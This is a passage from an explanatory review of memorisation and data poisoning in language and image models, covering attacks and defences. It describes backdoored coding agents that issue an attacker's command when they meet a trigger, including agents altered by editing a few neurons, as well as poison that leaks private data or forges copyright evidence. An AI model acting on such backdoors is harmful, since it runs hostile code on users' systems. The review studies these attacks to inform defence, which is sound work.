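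The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then post-trained every model on clean data in three stages, using ordinary examples, then preferred answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

One study compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking prose, such as a technical note, that stated the link between the trigger and the command. Declarations worked better in most settings, probably because post-training teaches the model a new conversation format, which a memorised conversation may not match, but does not correct a false claim. Declarations are also harder to filter because they don't look like chat transcripts.

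They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows results for declarations at a 0.1% poisoning rate, after all post-training. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

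| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Counting success over 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in a single attempt. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. The true average per attempt is at least that high, because some prompts are more vulnerable than others. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that an agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

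The backdoor was barely detectable right after pretraining, when the models had not yet learned the format in which the agent works. It emerged during the first stage of post-training and then barely changed. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the company-name trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Testing only the pretrained model would have missed the backdoor, and so would running ordinary tests on the finished agent. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model of the same size, and they never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks.

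A poisoning rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. At 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still occasionally ran the command. Complex behaviour that has to survive clean post-training thus seems to need much more poison than gibberish does. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of text, so their results do not show whether success here depends on the amount of poison or its rate. With the poison and the clean text held constant, larger models picked up the backdoor more readily.

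### Single concepts in image models

Poisoned images in a generator's training set often have to compete with clean images of the same thing. Nightshade, an attack that Shan and colleagues published in 2024, exploited the small number of clean images for any one concept. Suppose one caption in 50,000 mentions a lighthouse. A training set of 160 million images, the size used for Stable Diffusion 1.4, would contain 3,200 lighthouse pictures. An attacker who wants to change what the model draws for "lighthouse" has to outweigh only those 3,200 pictures.

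Nightshade's poisoned images look normal and have correct captions, but small pixel changes lead the model to associate the captions with something else. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that draws cats when asked for a dog. This is a corrupted concept, because the fault appears for everyone who asks for a dog.

### Logos that need no trigger

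Jang and colleagues wanted a brand's logo to appear in generated pictures even when users had not asked for it and had typed nothing unusual. They based their approach on what happened when they fine-tuned the image generator SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy appeared in every picture they generated afterwards, including a campfire scene. Because no caption accounted for the toy, the model learned it as a feature of pictures in general.

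They then used automated image editing to blend logos into existing pictures in a matching style, for example on a backpack. In a test with 25 edited and 25 original pictures, people rarely noticed the edits. The language model GPT-4o rejected the edited pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals.

Jang and colleagues measured the attack by fine-tuning SDXL on the poisoned datasets and using a detector to find the logo in new images. The table gives the percentage of generated images that contained the logo when the poisoned dataset was a collection of high-quality general images. For the right-hand column, the logo appeared only in training images of backpacks, and the test prompts asked for backpacks.

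| Poisoned share of the fine-tuning set | No trigger | "Backpack" as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 8.5 |
| 5% | – | 48.5 |
| 10% | – | 61.0 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 78.5 |
| 50% | 25.6 | – |
| 100% | 45.0 | – |

Without a trigger, the poisoning rate matters because every clean image trains the model to leave the logo out. A model that matched its training data exactly would put the logo in a quarter of its images if a quarter of the training images had it. SDXL produced the logo less than half as often as expected when 25% or 100% of the training images contained it. With "backpack" as the trigger, only images of backpacks affect whether the model learns to add the logo to backpacks, so poisoning a small part of the dataset is enough.

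These figures apply to fine-tuning on a dataset in which the attacker prepared a large share of the images, a realistic situation for a hobbyist who downloads a dataset from a stranger. They are not evidence that poisoning a quarter of a large model's pretraining images would make it produce a logo. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned another model on images generated by the poisoned one, that model also produced the logo.

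Lapid and Dubin's attack on ControlNet is closer to the language-model backdoors. Its trigger is a small logo in the corner of the picture from which ControlNet takes its outlines. When the logo is present, the model produces an obscene image regardless of the prompt. When they poisoned ten of the 1,000 images in a training set, the attack worked in 64% to 98% of tests, depending on the dataset and the version of Stable Diffusion.

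The gap between ten examples and 250 may be smaller than it sounds, because training ran for up to 100 passes and the model may have processed each of the ten 100 times. The results are also noisy. On one combination, success fell from 98% with 1% poison to 74% with 5%, and each dataset had only 100 test images.

### Attackers who control the training or the weights

In all of these attacks, the poisoned examples can take effect under ordinary training, without the attacker's help. Many published backdoors for image models require more than poisoned examples. BadDiffusion (2023) alters the diffusion process itself during training, so that a pattern in the starting noise leads to an image of the attacker's choice. Uploading pictures to the web is not enough for this attack, because the attacker has to train the model and persuade others to download it.

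Many people often work on the same image model, so several of them could each plant backdoors in it. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attackers who modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another. Each backdoor tied a trigger word to one subject. For example, adding the trigger to a prompt for sunglasses might produce a sandwich, while an ordinary prompt for sunglasses still worked.

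Most earlier methods broke down as the number of backdoors grew, because the planted associations interfered with one another and with normal use. Wang and colleagues' method, Hydra, picks trigger words that disturb other subjects as little as possible and trains the model to ignore a trigger that appears with the wrong subject. The table compares Hydra with two earlier methods on subjects from LAION captions, using an automatic check of whether each image matches its intended content. For comparison, the original model's images matched normal prompts 95.9% of the time.

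| Method | Backdoor success, 50 backdoors | Backdoor success, 500 backdoors | Normal prompts correct, 50 backdoors | Normal prompts correct, 500 backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 75.2% | 19.3% | 56.2% | 18.6% |
| Nightshade | 82.2% | 90.8% | 80.8% | 56.7% |
| Hydra | 96.2% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 93.4% |

Hydra has a large advantage on this dataset, but some of the other figures may be unreliable. The results for EvilEdit, which rewrites a few weights directly, are identical to the decimal on all three datasets in the study, so they probably come from a single measurement. On ImageNet, Hydra got only 61.7% of normal prompts right with 50 backdoors but 90.1% with 500, even though more backdoors should have caused more interference.

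Attackers who control training can also restore the abilities that a model loses through poisoning. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, planted backdoors in two open-weight language models that work as coding agents by fine-tuning them on poisoned examples. When the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a search result, the agent issues a harmful command alongside its normal work or instead of it. The fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, but a short round of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place.

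The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of tests. Syros and colleagues could make it work across several agent programs or restrict it to one. Some of the backdoored models beat the clean originals on standard benchmarks, which would give users a reason to choose them. The researchers still found coding agents harder to backdoor than chat models, because the agents have to reason coherently over long tasks.

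An attacker can even plant a backdoor without training the model. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, a technique that does this by editing fewer than ten of an agent's neurons. According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), the edited neurons rarely activate, so the change barely affects ordinary behaviour. In one example, a change of date triggered the backdoor during a routine task, and the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code.

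The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come from a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Poison counts and poisoning rates don't apply to this attack, and inspecting the training data would not reveal it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot the unusual edits.

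### Protest and known incidents

Two days after describing the neuron edits, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of its named contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two are not independent evidence of the threat.

The experiments described here are demonstrations in which researchers poisoned models they had trained or modified themselves. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Pogorelec. Souly and colleagues stress that they did not carry out a complete attack, from planted web pages to a finished assistant. The lack of known incidents is only weak reassurance, since a backdoor causes no incident until it is triggered.

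Some people openly try to poison models. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, for the programs that collect training text to find. The data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous member told *The Register* that those involved work for major US AI companies. On the project's website, its members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they intend to damage it. Earlier software let artists alter their images to disrupt models trained on them, but Poison Fountain aims at general damage on a much larger scale.

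It is unknown whether the project has damaged any model. Landymore notes that its effect depends on how many sites take part and on whether companies can filter the data out. The 250-document result is little evidence of the project's chances, because buggy code without a trigger has to compete with all the working code in the training set. The success of the logos without a trigger depended on their share of the data. If the same is true of code, the project's buggy code would have to make up a large share of the code that a model trains on, although a developer would still have to spend effort removing much smaller amounts.

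## How do memorisation and poisoning make each other worse?

An attacker who can add examples to a training set can make the model leak data that other people contributed, or make it reproduce a work that was never in the training set. Memorisation also makes poisoning worse, because a model that copies its training data copies the attacker's examples too.

### Poison that exposes other people's data

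Suppose the bakery's competitor wants the phone number from the complaint about the wedding cake. He knows that it comes at the end of the email, after the words "please call me on". Using a method from *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), he could send the bakery many messages in which the same words are followed by a row of zeros.

The method aims to increase a target's influence, which is how much the model changes when the target is in the training set. This is a separate goal from making the model memorise the target, which can even reduce that influence. In membership inference, for example, an attacker who added copies of the target would learn nothing, because the model would fit the target closely whether or not it had trained on the original.

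The idea is easiest to see in a classifier that gives each input the majority label of its three nearest training examples. The attacker adds two exact copies of a photograph to the training set, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. If the original is also in the training set, the three nearest examples are the original and its two exact copies. Two of them have the right label, so the classifier answers correctly. If the original is absent, the altered copy takes its place and the classifier answers wrongly. The attacker can therefore tell whether the original was in the training set by querying the classifier once with the photograph.

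Neural networks don't behave so neatly, but Tramèr and colleagues got a similar effect by adding copies of a target picture that all had the same wrong label. Without poison, a classifier's confidence that one picture showed a ship was 99.99% to 100% if it had trained on the picture and 99.98% to 100% if it had not. With 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% if it had trained on the picture and 0% to 2.4% if it had not, which made the two cases much easier to tell apart. Eight mislabelled copies per picture raised the share of training pictures that the attack identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

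To test language models, they trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text, into which they had inserted a secret six-digit number after an opening of 125 tokens. The attacker knows the opening and ranks all million possible numbers by how probable the model finds them. Any model favours familiar numbers such as 123456, so the attacker also trains shadow models without the secret and subtracts their average score. The measure of success is the secret's exposure in bits:

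$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)-\log_2(\text{rank of the true number}).$$

Exposure is 0 if the true number comes last in the ranking and about 20 if it comes first. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

| What the attacker does | Average exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| Ranks the numbers with the target model alone | 3.1 |
| Also trains shadow models | 7.4 |
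| Also adds the opening followed by zeros, 64 times | 9.2 |
| Also chooses an opening that the model finds hard to predict | 11.4 |

An attacker with shadow models but no poison needed a median of 9,018 guesses. The full attack reduced this to 230 and raised the share of secrets found within 100 guesses from 10% to 42%. The zeros help because they make the model confident in a wrong continuation, so the single true example has a larger relative effect on its predictions. The 64 insertions made up about 0.3% of the training text.

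Poisoning without shadow models raised the exposure from 3.1 to 7.3 bits, about as much as shadow models did without poisoning. That matters for large models, which few attackers could afford to train even once. However, the attacker has to know at least the eight tokens before the secret and see the probabilities that the model assigns. The experiments also used models that were small even for 2022.

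### Newer attacks on language models

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) added decoys to training data that contained secrets. If the data gives Alice's social security number, the attacker adds lines with the same wording and random numbers. Ordinary training would make these decoys more likely, so the attacker puts a few tokens, chosen with the help of a similar model, in front of each one. Training on the complete line then makes the decoy less likely when those tokens are absent. This leaves the real number as the only value the model strongly prefers.

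In one test on a small GPT-2, 100 such lines raised the probability of the real number from 0.003 to 0.44. Fifty lines raised it only to 0.09, while 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack by raising the loss around the secret too far. The attack worked on up to 86% of secrets in language models and 83% in models that handle both text and images.

The conditions in these experiments favoured the attacker, since the models trained for 20 passes through the data. The attacks also need far more poisoned data in total than the number of poisoned lines per secret suggests. For the models that handle images, Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 records among 200,000, so the attack needed 10,000 poisoned examples, or nearly 5% of the data.

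Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who sees only the text a model generates and knows no part of the target. A company fine-tunes the model on questions and answers sent in by its users. The attacker submits ordinary questions and answers, along with extra examples in which a request such as "Please provide a question about algebra" is answered with one of those same questions. The extra examples teach the model to produce questions on request, and the attacker hopes that it will produce other users' questions too.

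The researchers added 50 such examples to about 5,000 genuine ones and asked each finished model for roughly 40,000 questions. The share of other users' questions that came out almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics data, and from 1.90% to 5.85% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mathematics and coding questions. Poisoning was less effective in other cases. With 100 poisoned examples, the share rose only from 1.19% to 1.28% for a smaller Qwen model on the mathematics and coding set. On a set of short, general financial questions, the Qwen models mostly leaked more without poison.

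An attacker would also struggle to identify the copies. The 8.84% is roughly 440 questions among 40,000 outputs, and the researchers recognised them by comparing the outputs with the real training data. But the company would struggle to spot the poisoned examples. The best of four automatic filters found 39% of them, and 63% of the examples it flagged were genuine.

An attacker can also tamper with a model before its owner fine-tunes it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such attack, Privacy Backdoors, which makes membership inference more accurate. The attack also exposes examples that the attacker did not target if they resemble the targets. It was tested mainly on smaller language models. None of these studies tested a diffusion model, so it is unknown how well such attacks would work on image generators.

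### Poison that makes a model reproduce a chosen work

A copyright owner who wanted to sue a developer might try to make the developer's model reproduce a work it had never trained on. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this with a method called SilentBadDiffusion.

The attacker first uses a model that can interpret images to split the target picture into about five parts and describe each in a short phrase, such as "red eyes". A segmentation network cuts out each part. A language model then writes new captions that contain the phrase, and an image generator creates a new scene around the part to match. The attacker discards any result that looks too much like the target. Each remaining image has an accurate caption and contains one detail from the target. A model trained on these images can combine the details when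 a prompt lists all the phrases.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 100 passes over mixtures of clean and poisoned images, then generated 100 images from each trigger prompt. They counted an image as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the target was above 0.5. When the targets were Pokémon characters and the clean images were other Pokémon, 9.1% of the outputs were copies at a poisoning rate of 5% and 32.9% at a rate of 10%. When the targets were images generated by Midjourney and the clean images came from LAION, 17.1% and 47.6% were copies at the same two rates.

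The Pokémon figures are hard to interpret because the average Pokémon picture already scored 0.49 against its closest neighbour in the clean set. A score just above 0.5 may therefore reflect little more than a resemblance between two characters. This problem probably affects the Midjourney targets less, because they came from a different source than the clean images.

The attack generally worked better on later versions of the model. At a 10% poisoning rate, the share of copies on the Pokémon set rose from 8.6% for version 1.1 to 32.9% for version 1.4, which is the same design after further training. The attack was slightly less effective on version 1.5 than on 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the overall trend to later versions being better at combining several elements in one picture.

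Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to text in *PoisonedParrot*. They took a 32-word passage from a book and extracted every overlapping run of a few words, which gives 28 runs if each is five words long. They had a language model write a new paragraph around each run, cut the paragraphs to about 32 words each, and mixed them into some 40,000 samples from other books at a rate of 2%.

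At that rate there are about 800 poisoned samples, so each of the 28 runs appears about 29 times. This helps explain the main result, that Llama 7B reproduced the passage after fine-tuning about as closely as a model trained on 30 exact copies. Each run teaches the model which word follows the previous four, and because the runs overlap, the model can rebuild the passage one word at a time.

The researchers gave the finished model the first quarter of the passage, generated 10,000 continuations and scored the one closest to the rest of the passage. Scoring the average continuation led to the same conclusions. They also tested Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on which the poison worked better than exact copies.

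PoisonedParrot also makes membership inference unreliable. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made four standard tests just strict enough not to flag the passage, which the model had not trained on. On a clean model, the tests still identified 72% to 90% of the real training samples. On a model poisoned with six-word runs, they identified 2% to 15%, because the passage looked more like training data than most of the real samples did. A copyright owner could use such a test as false evidence that the developer had trained on the work.

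### Why removing duplicates misses both attacks

Exact deduplication compares whole records and keeps one of each. It would find nothing to remove here, because neither attack adds the same record twice or adds the original. Only part of each record repeats. Earlier work on an artificial grammar found that models first memorise strings made of common parts, even when no string occurs twice, and these two attacks exploit that tendency.

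Searching for near-duplicates of the protected work doesn't help much either. On average, the poisoned image closest to a Pokémon target had an SSCD similarity score of 0.44, while the closest clean image scored 0.49. A threshold low enough to remove the poisoned images would therefore remove clean ones first. In the text attack, the poisoned paragraphs resembled the protected passage much less than paraphrases of it did.

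Goldfish loss, a training method meant to prevent word-for-word memorisation, fails against PoisonedParrot for a related reason. It leaves some tokens out of the loss, choosing them based on the preceding tokens, usually 13. Exact copies of a passage have the same preceding tokens, so the method leaves out the same tokens each time and the model never learns them. In PoisonedParrot, each short run follows different text, so the omitted tokens vary and the model eventually learns all the tokens.

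Filtering out text that a language model finds improbable also fails, because the poisoned paragraphs read naturally. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues had more success with ParrotTrap, a filter that looks for samples with many three-word sequences that also occur in many other samples. For windows of five to seven words, it removed over 85% of the poison and less than 20% of the clean data. It performed poorly for shorter windows, and an attacker who paraphrased the runs might avoid it altogether.

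### Copying that strengthens poison

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, poisoned diffusion models by changing only the training data, using a method developed for image classifiers. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Imagenette and on Caltech15, which has 200 pictures of each of 15 kinds of object. For Imagenette, the target caption was "a photo of a garbage truck". They stamped a small black-and-white square on some pictures of other things, such as churches or golf balls, and gave them this caption. They left the pictures of real garbage trucks unmarked.

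At a poisoning rate of 10%, the model generated 1,000 images for the target caption. The square appeared in 73.4% of them: 54.0% showed it with the wrong subject, as in the poisoned data, and 19.4% showed it with a garbage truck, a combination absent from the training set. Another 26.1% showed ordinary garbage trucks. Image quality for other captions hardly changed, with an FID of 22.88 compared with 22.91 for a model trained on clean data.

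Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification, but comparing 73.4% with the 10% poisoning rate exaggerates it. The model draws what it has learned for one caption, so the relevant comparison is the share of training images with that caption that have the square. If $p$ is the poisoning rate, $N_{\text{target}}$ the number of real target images and $N_{\text{other}}$ the number of other images, this share is

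$$\frac{p\,N_{\text{other}}}{p\,N_{\text{other}}+N_{\text{target}}}.$$

With ten classes of equal size and a poisoning rate of 10%, it is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The table shows the same comparison for two poisoning rates on both datasets.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Trigger in training images with the target caption | Trigger in generated images | With the wrong subject | With the right subject |
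|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 5% | 31% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| Imagenette, 10% | 47% | 73.4% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 90.4% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

Amplification occurs in all four cases, mostly because the trigger spreads to pictures of the right subject. On Imagenette, the share of pictures with the wrong subject is only slightly higher than a model that matched its training data would produce. Guidance probably contributes, because the square is one of the features that distinguish this caption from the others. Stronger guidance made the amplification worse, which is consistent with this explanation.

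At poisoning rates below about 5%, most generated images with the trigger showed the right subject, so the damage was an unwanted mark. From about 5% upwards, most showed the wrong subject.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether duplication makes the poison stronger by comparing triggers on duplicated training images with triggers on random ones. When the trigger was on duplicated images, the generated images were much more similar to their closest training images, and SSCD similarity scores rose from below 0.3 to well above it. The model therefore copied more, although 0.3 is far below the thresholds that other studies use for a near-exact copy.

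The additional damage was small. Poisoning duplicates raised the share of images with the trigger and the wrong subject by 0.5 to 4.0 percentage points, and the share with the trigger and the right subject by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Two samples of 1,000 images can differ by about two points by chance, so chance could explain most of these differences individually. But every difference was an increase, which is modest evidence that duplicates strengthen poison.

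### Poison is easier to find in generated images

Amplification can also help the developer detect poisoning. Pan and colleagues ran three existing poison detectors on the training images and on the same number of images generated by the poisoned model. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where random guessing scores 0.5. Scores were higher on the generated images in all 54 combinations of dataset, detector, trigger and poisoning rate, by between 0.001 and 0.252. For a faint Hello Kitty pattern on 5% of Imagenette, one detector's score rose from 0.561 to 0.766 and another's from 0.873 to 0.990.

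The method detects that the training set contains poison, but it doesn't identify the poisoned images. It also requires generating images for the affected caption, which is easy with ten captions and much harder with millions.

At low poisoning rates, the generated images can also replace the poisoned data for training a classifier, since most of those that contain the trigger show the right subject. With 1% of Imagenette poisoned, a classifier trained on the poisoned data misclassified 87.1% of pictures with the trigger square as garbage trucks. Training on generated images instead reduced this to 0.65%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 99.4% to 96.9%. At a 5% poisoning rate, a classifier trained on generated images still misclassified 55.6% of pictures with the square as garbage trucks.

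### Does the number of copies matter more than their share?

Memorisation and poisoning may both depend on how many examples of something a model is trained on, regardless of their share of the training data. Almost all the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in a training set of 160 million, where 100 images are about 0.00006% of the total. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor, which was 0.00016% of the training text for their largest model.

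The Stable Diffusion figure is weak evidence for this idea. The search started from the most-duplicated images, so it was unlikely to find memorised images with few copies, and three images extracted from Imagen had occurred only once. The search also covered a single training set, in which 100 copies are always the same share of the data, so it could not show whether the number of copies or their share matters. Souly and colleagues did vary the size of the dataset, but they studied a very different task. Storing a photograph takes far more information than learning to write gibberish after a trigger, so there is no reason to expect the two to need similar numbers of examples.

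The SilentBadDiffusion experiments test this more directly for image models, and their results suggest that the share of poisoned images matters more than the number. Wang and colleagues kept about 118 poisoned images while adding clean ones, then kept 10,000 clean images while removing poisoned ones. Every run made 100 passes over the training data, so the model saw each poisoned image equally often. The table orders the results by poisoning rate.

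| Poisoned images | Clean images | Poisoning rate | Generated images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The attack's success rate falls steadily as the poisoning rate falls. At similar poisoning rates, 118 poisoned images (0.40%) did little better than 36 (0.36%). The attack can still do harm on a large dataset, because a copyright owner needs only one convincing copy, and at a success rate of 1.13% one would turn up in about 90 attempts.

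Furukawa and Oprea found the opposite for text. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, their attack leaked about the same amount regardless of the size of the fine-tuning set.

These results may be compatible if only the clean examples that compete with the poison weaken it. Souly and colleagues' trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so extra clean text did not contradict it. Few clean examples compete with a duplicated photograph that has a distinctive caption, either. But SilentBadDiffusion's prompts consist of ordinary descriptive phrases, and a larger clean dataset contains more pictures that connect similar words with other things. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the clean captions used such words.

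## What reduces memorisation and poisoning, and at what cost?

Developers can counter memorisation and poisoning by cleaning the data, changing how the model trains, or testing and repairing the finished model. Cleaning is the most dependable when it removes the problem examples, because a model can't leak or be poisoned by an example it never trained on. Only differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee, which weakens quickly when an attacker plants many examples.

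### Cleaning the training data

Repeated images are the easiest to extract, so the obvious first step is to remove near-duplicates. Finding them is hard because a set of 160 million images contains about 13 quadrillion pairs, and each image at Stable Diffusion's resolution has 786,432 colour values. Nasr and colleagues reduced each image to 512 numbers with CLIP, a network that gives similar numbers to similar pictures, and compared those numbers instead of the colour values.

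"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested deduplication by removing 5,275 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and retraining the diffusion model. Among about a million generated images, the number of training images reproduced fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The paper predicts a larger effect on web collections, where extraction was much more closely linked to repetition, but it did not test this by retraining a model of that size.

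Deduplication takes some computing time and removes a little data, but developers sometimes repeat documents on purpose. Google did so to give better sources more weight in the training text for its language model VaultGemma, where some documents could appear up to seven times (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Deduplication also does not stop a model from memorising some images that appear only once, and it misses attacks that spread a protected work across many different examples.

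Developers also filter training data by content. Google screened VaultGemma's text for certain personal information and took steps to reduce word-for-word recitation. Gemma 2, an earlier Google model trained on the same text with the same filters, still showed detectable memorisation, so filtering was not enough on its own.

Another approach uses the model's behaviour during training to find examples it is likely to memorise. Patel and Shanbhag (2025), in *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions*, count how often an example's loss falls below a threshold and then rises above it in the next pass through the data. In a small language model, removing the 5% of examples with the highest counts reduced the extraction of planted test strings from 100% to 40% and raised perplexity by only 0.5%. The evidence is thin because they tested only small models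 and their abstract and results section give different figures. The method also needs several passes, whereas large language models often make about one.

A filter against poison mainly forces the attacker to plant more documents. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a filter that removed 60% of the poison would stop an attacker who planted 250, but not one who expected the filter and planted 625. A filter that removes a share $f$ of the poison multiplies the number of documents needed by $1/(1-f)$. The best filter tested against Furukawa and Oprea's attack found 39% of the poison, which would multiply the number by only 1.6. Filters also discard good data. Wrongly removing 1% of the text for Souly and colleagues' largest model would discard 2.6 billion tokens.

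### Checking where data came from

A developer can also record where each item came from and check whether it has changed since someone inspected it. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, makes this check easy because altering the file changes the code. The check matters for collections such as LAION, which consist of links and captions, because whoever controls a web address can replace the picture behind it after the collection's makers have looked at it.

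Harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also fail a hash check, so the developer loses some good images. A matching hash proves only that a file is unchanged, so it gives no protection against a page that was malicious from the start. For pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia's, a developer could use only text that has gone unchanged for some weeks, which gives volunteers time to undo malicious edits.

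The same check applies to finished models. A company that recorded the hash of its weights would notice if someone later edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor, unless the intruder could also replace the recorded hash. The check would not reveal a backdoor the publisher had planted before release.

Knowing where the data came from also helps protect privacy, because a developer can leave out whole categories of sources, such as patient forums, instead of trying to recognise each private detail.

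### Stopping before copying begins

On a large dataset, early stopping has no downside and saves computing time, because a model can train for longer before it starts copying when there are more examples. But image quality is a poor signal for when to stop. Nasr and colleagues recovered 1,280 training images from CIFAR-10 models that had been stopped at their best FID.

Measuring memorisation directly gives a better signal. Developers can count near-copies among generated images, or plant "canaries", artificial examples made for the test. Nasr and colleagues put images of random noise into a training set and measured their exposure, which compares them with similar images left out. Some canaries reached the maximum possible exposure after only two insertions. The test requires training one model, while a strong membership inference attack requires training many.

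Early stopping fails when the dataset is so small that the model is already copying training images by the time it generates good ones, as with many medical collections and hobbyists' fine-tuning sets. It also fails to protect duplicated images, since a model copies them long before the rest.

Stopping training early is a poor defence against poisoning. If an attacker had scattered 250 poisoned documents evenly through a dataset, a developer would have to stop after 40% of the training to limit the model to 100 of them.

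### How differential privacy works

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result only slightly. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example, and any set $O$ of possible results, the method $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

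The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one example can change the odds, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for that limit to fail. The limit is a factor of 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the bakery trained its model on the wedding-cake complaint. If $\delta$ is negligible, studying the model could raise his confidence to at most 73% if it was trained with $\varepsilon=1$, or 99.995% with $\varepsilon=10$. These limits hold against any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, because processing the finished model without the data reveals nothing more about them.

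The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each training step in two ways. In ordinary training, each example in a batch yields a gradient, a list of suggested changes to the weights, and the model follows the average. DP-SGD first clips each gradient, shortening any that is longer than a limit $C$. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Then it adds Gaussian noise to the total. For a batch of expected size $B$, the model follows

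$$\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_i \min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)g_i+C\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\right],$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$ and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

Clipping stops an unusual example from changing the weights much more than the others do, and the noise hides whether any particular example was in the training data. The model still learns patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. Larger batches therefore give a better model for the same $\varepsilon$, but they need more computing power.

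### The cost to images

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues concluded that existing privacy techniques did not offer an acceptable trade-off between privacy and quality, because DP-SGD training on CIFAR-10 diverged every time, even with $\varepsilon$ around 50, where the privacy guarantee is very weak. Clipping or noise alone was enough to make training fail. Other researchers had already successfully trained small diffusion models with DP-SGD, so the result did not show that private training was impossible.

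Later results vary widely. In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, a private diffusion model trained on photographs of animal faces at $\varepsilon=8$ produced nothing resembling a face. Its FID was 286.7, worse than that of a model in the same 2025 study trained only on blurred versions of the photographs.

Gong and colleagues got better results by teaching the model simple features first. Their method, FETA-Pro, starts with averages of many training images. One person's picture barely affects such an average, so a little noise is enough to protect it. The model then learns coarse textures from noisy statistics of the whole dataset, and finally trains on the pictures themselves with DP-SGD. The table compares its FID on CIFAR-10 with published results collected in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026). The studies differ in their details,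 so only the large gaps are meaningful.

| Method | Trained first on public images | $\varepsilon$ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
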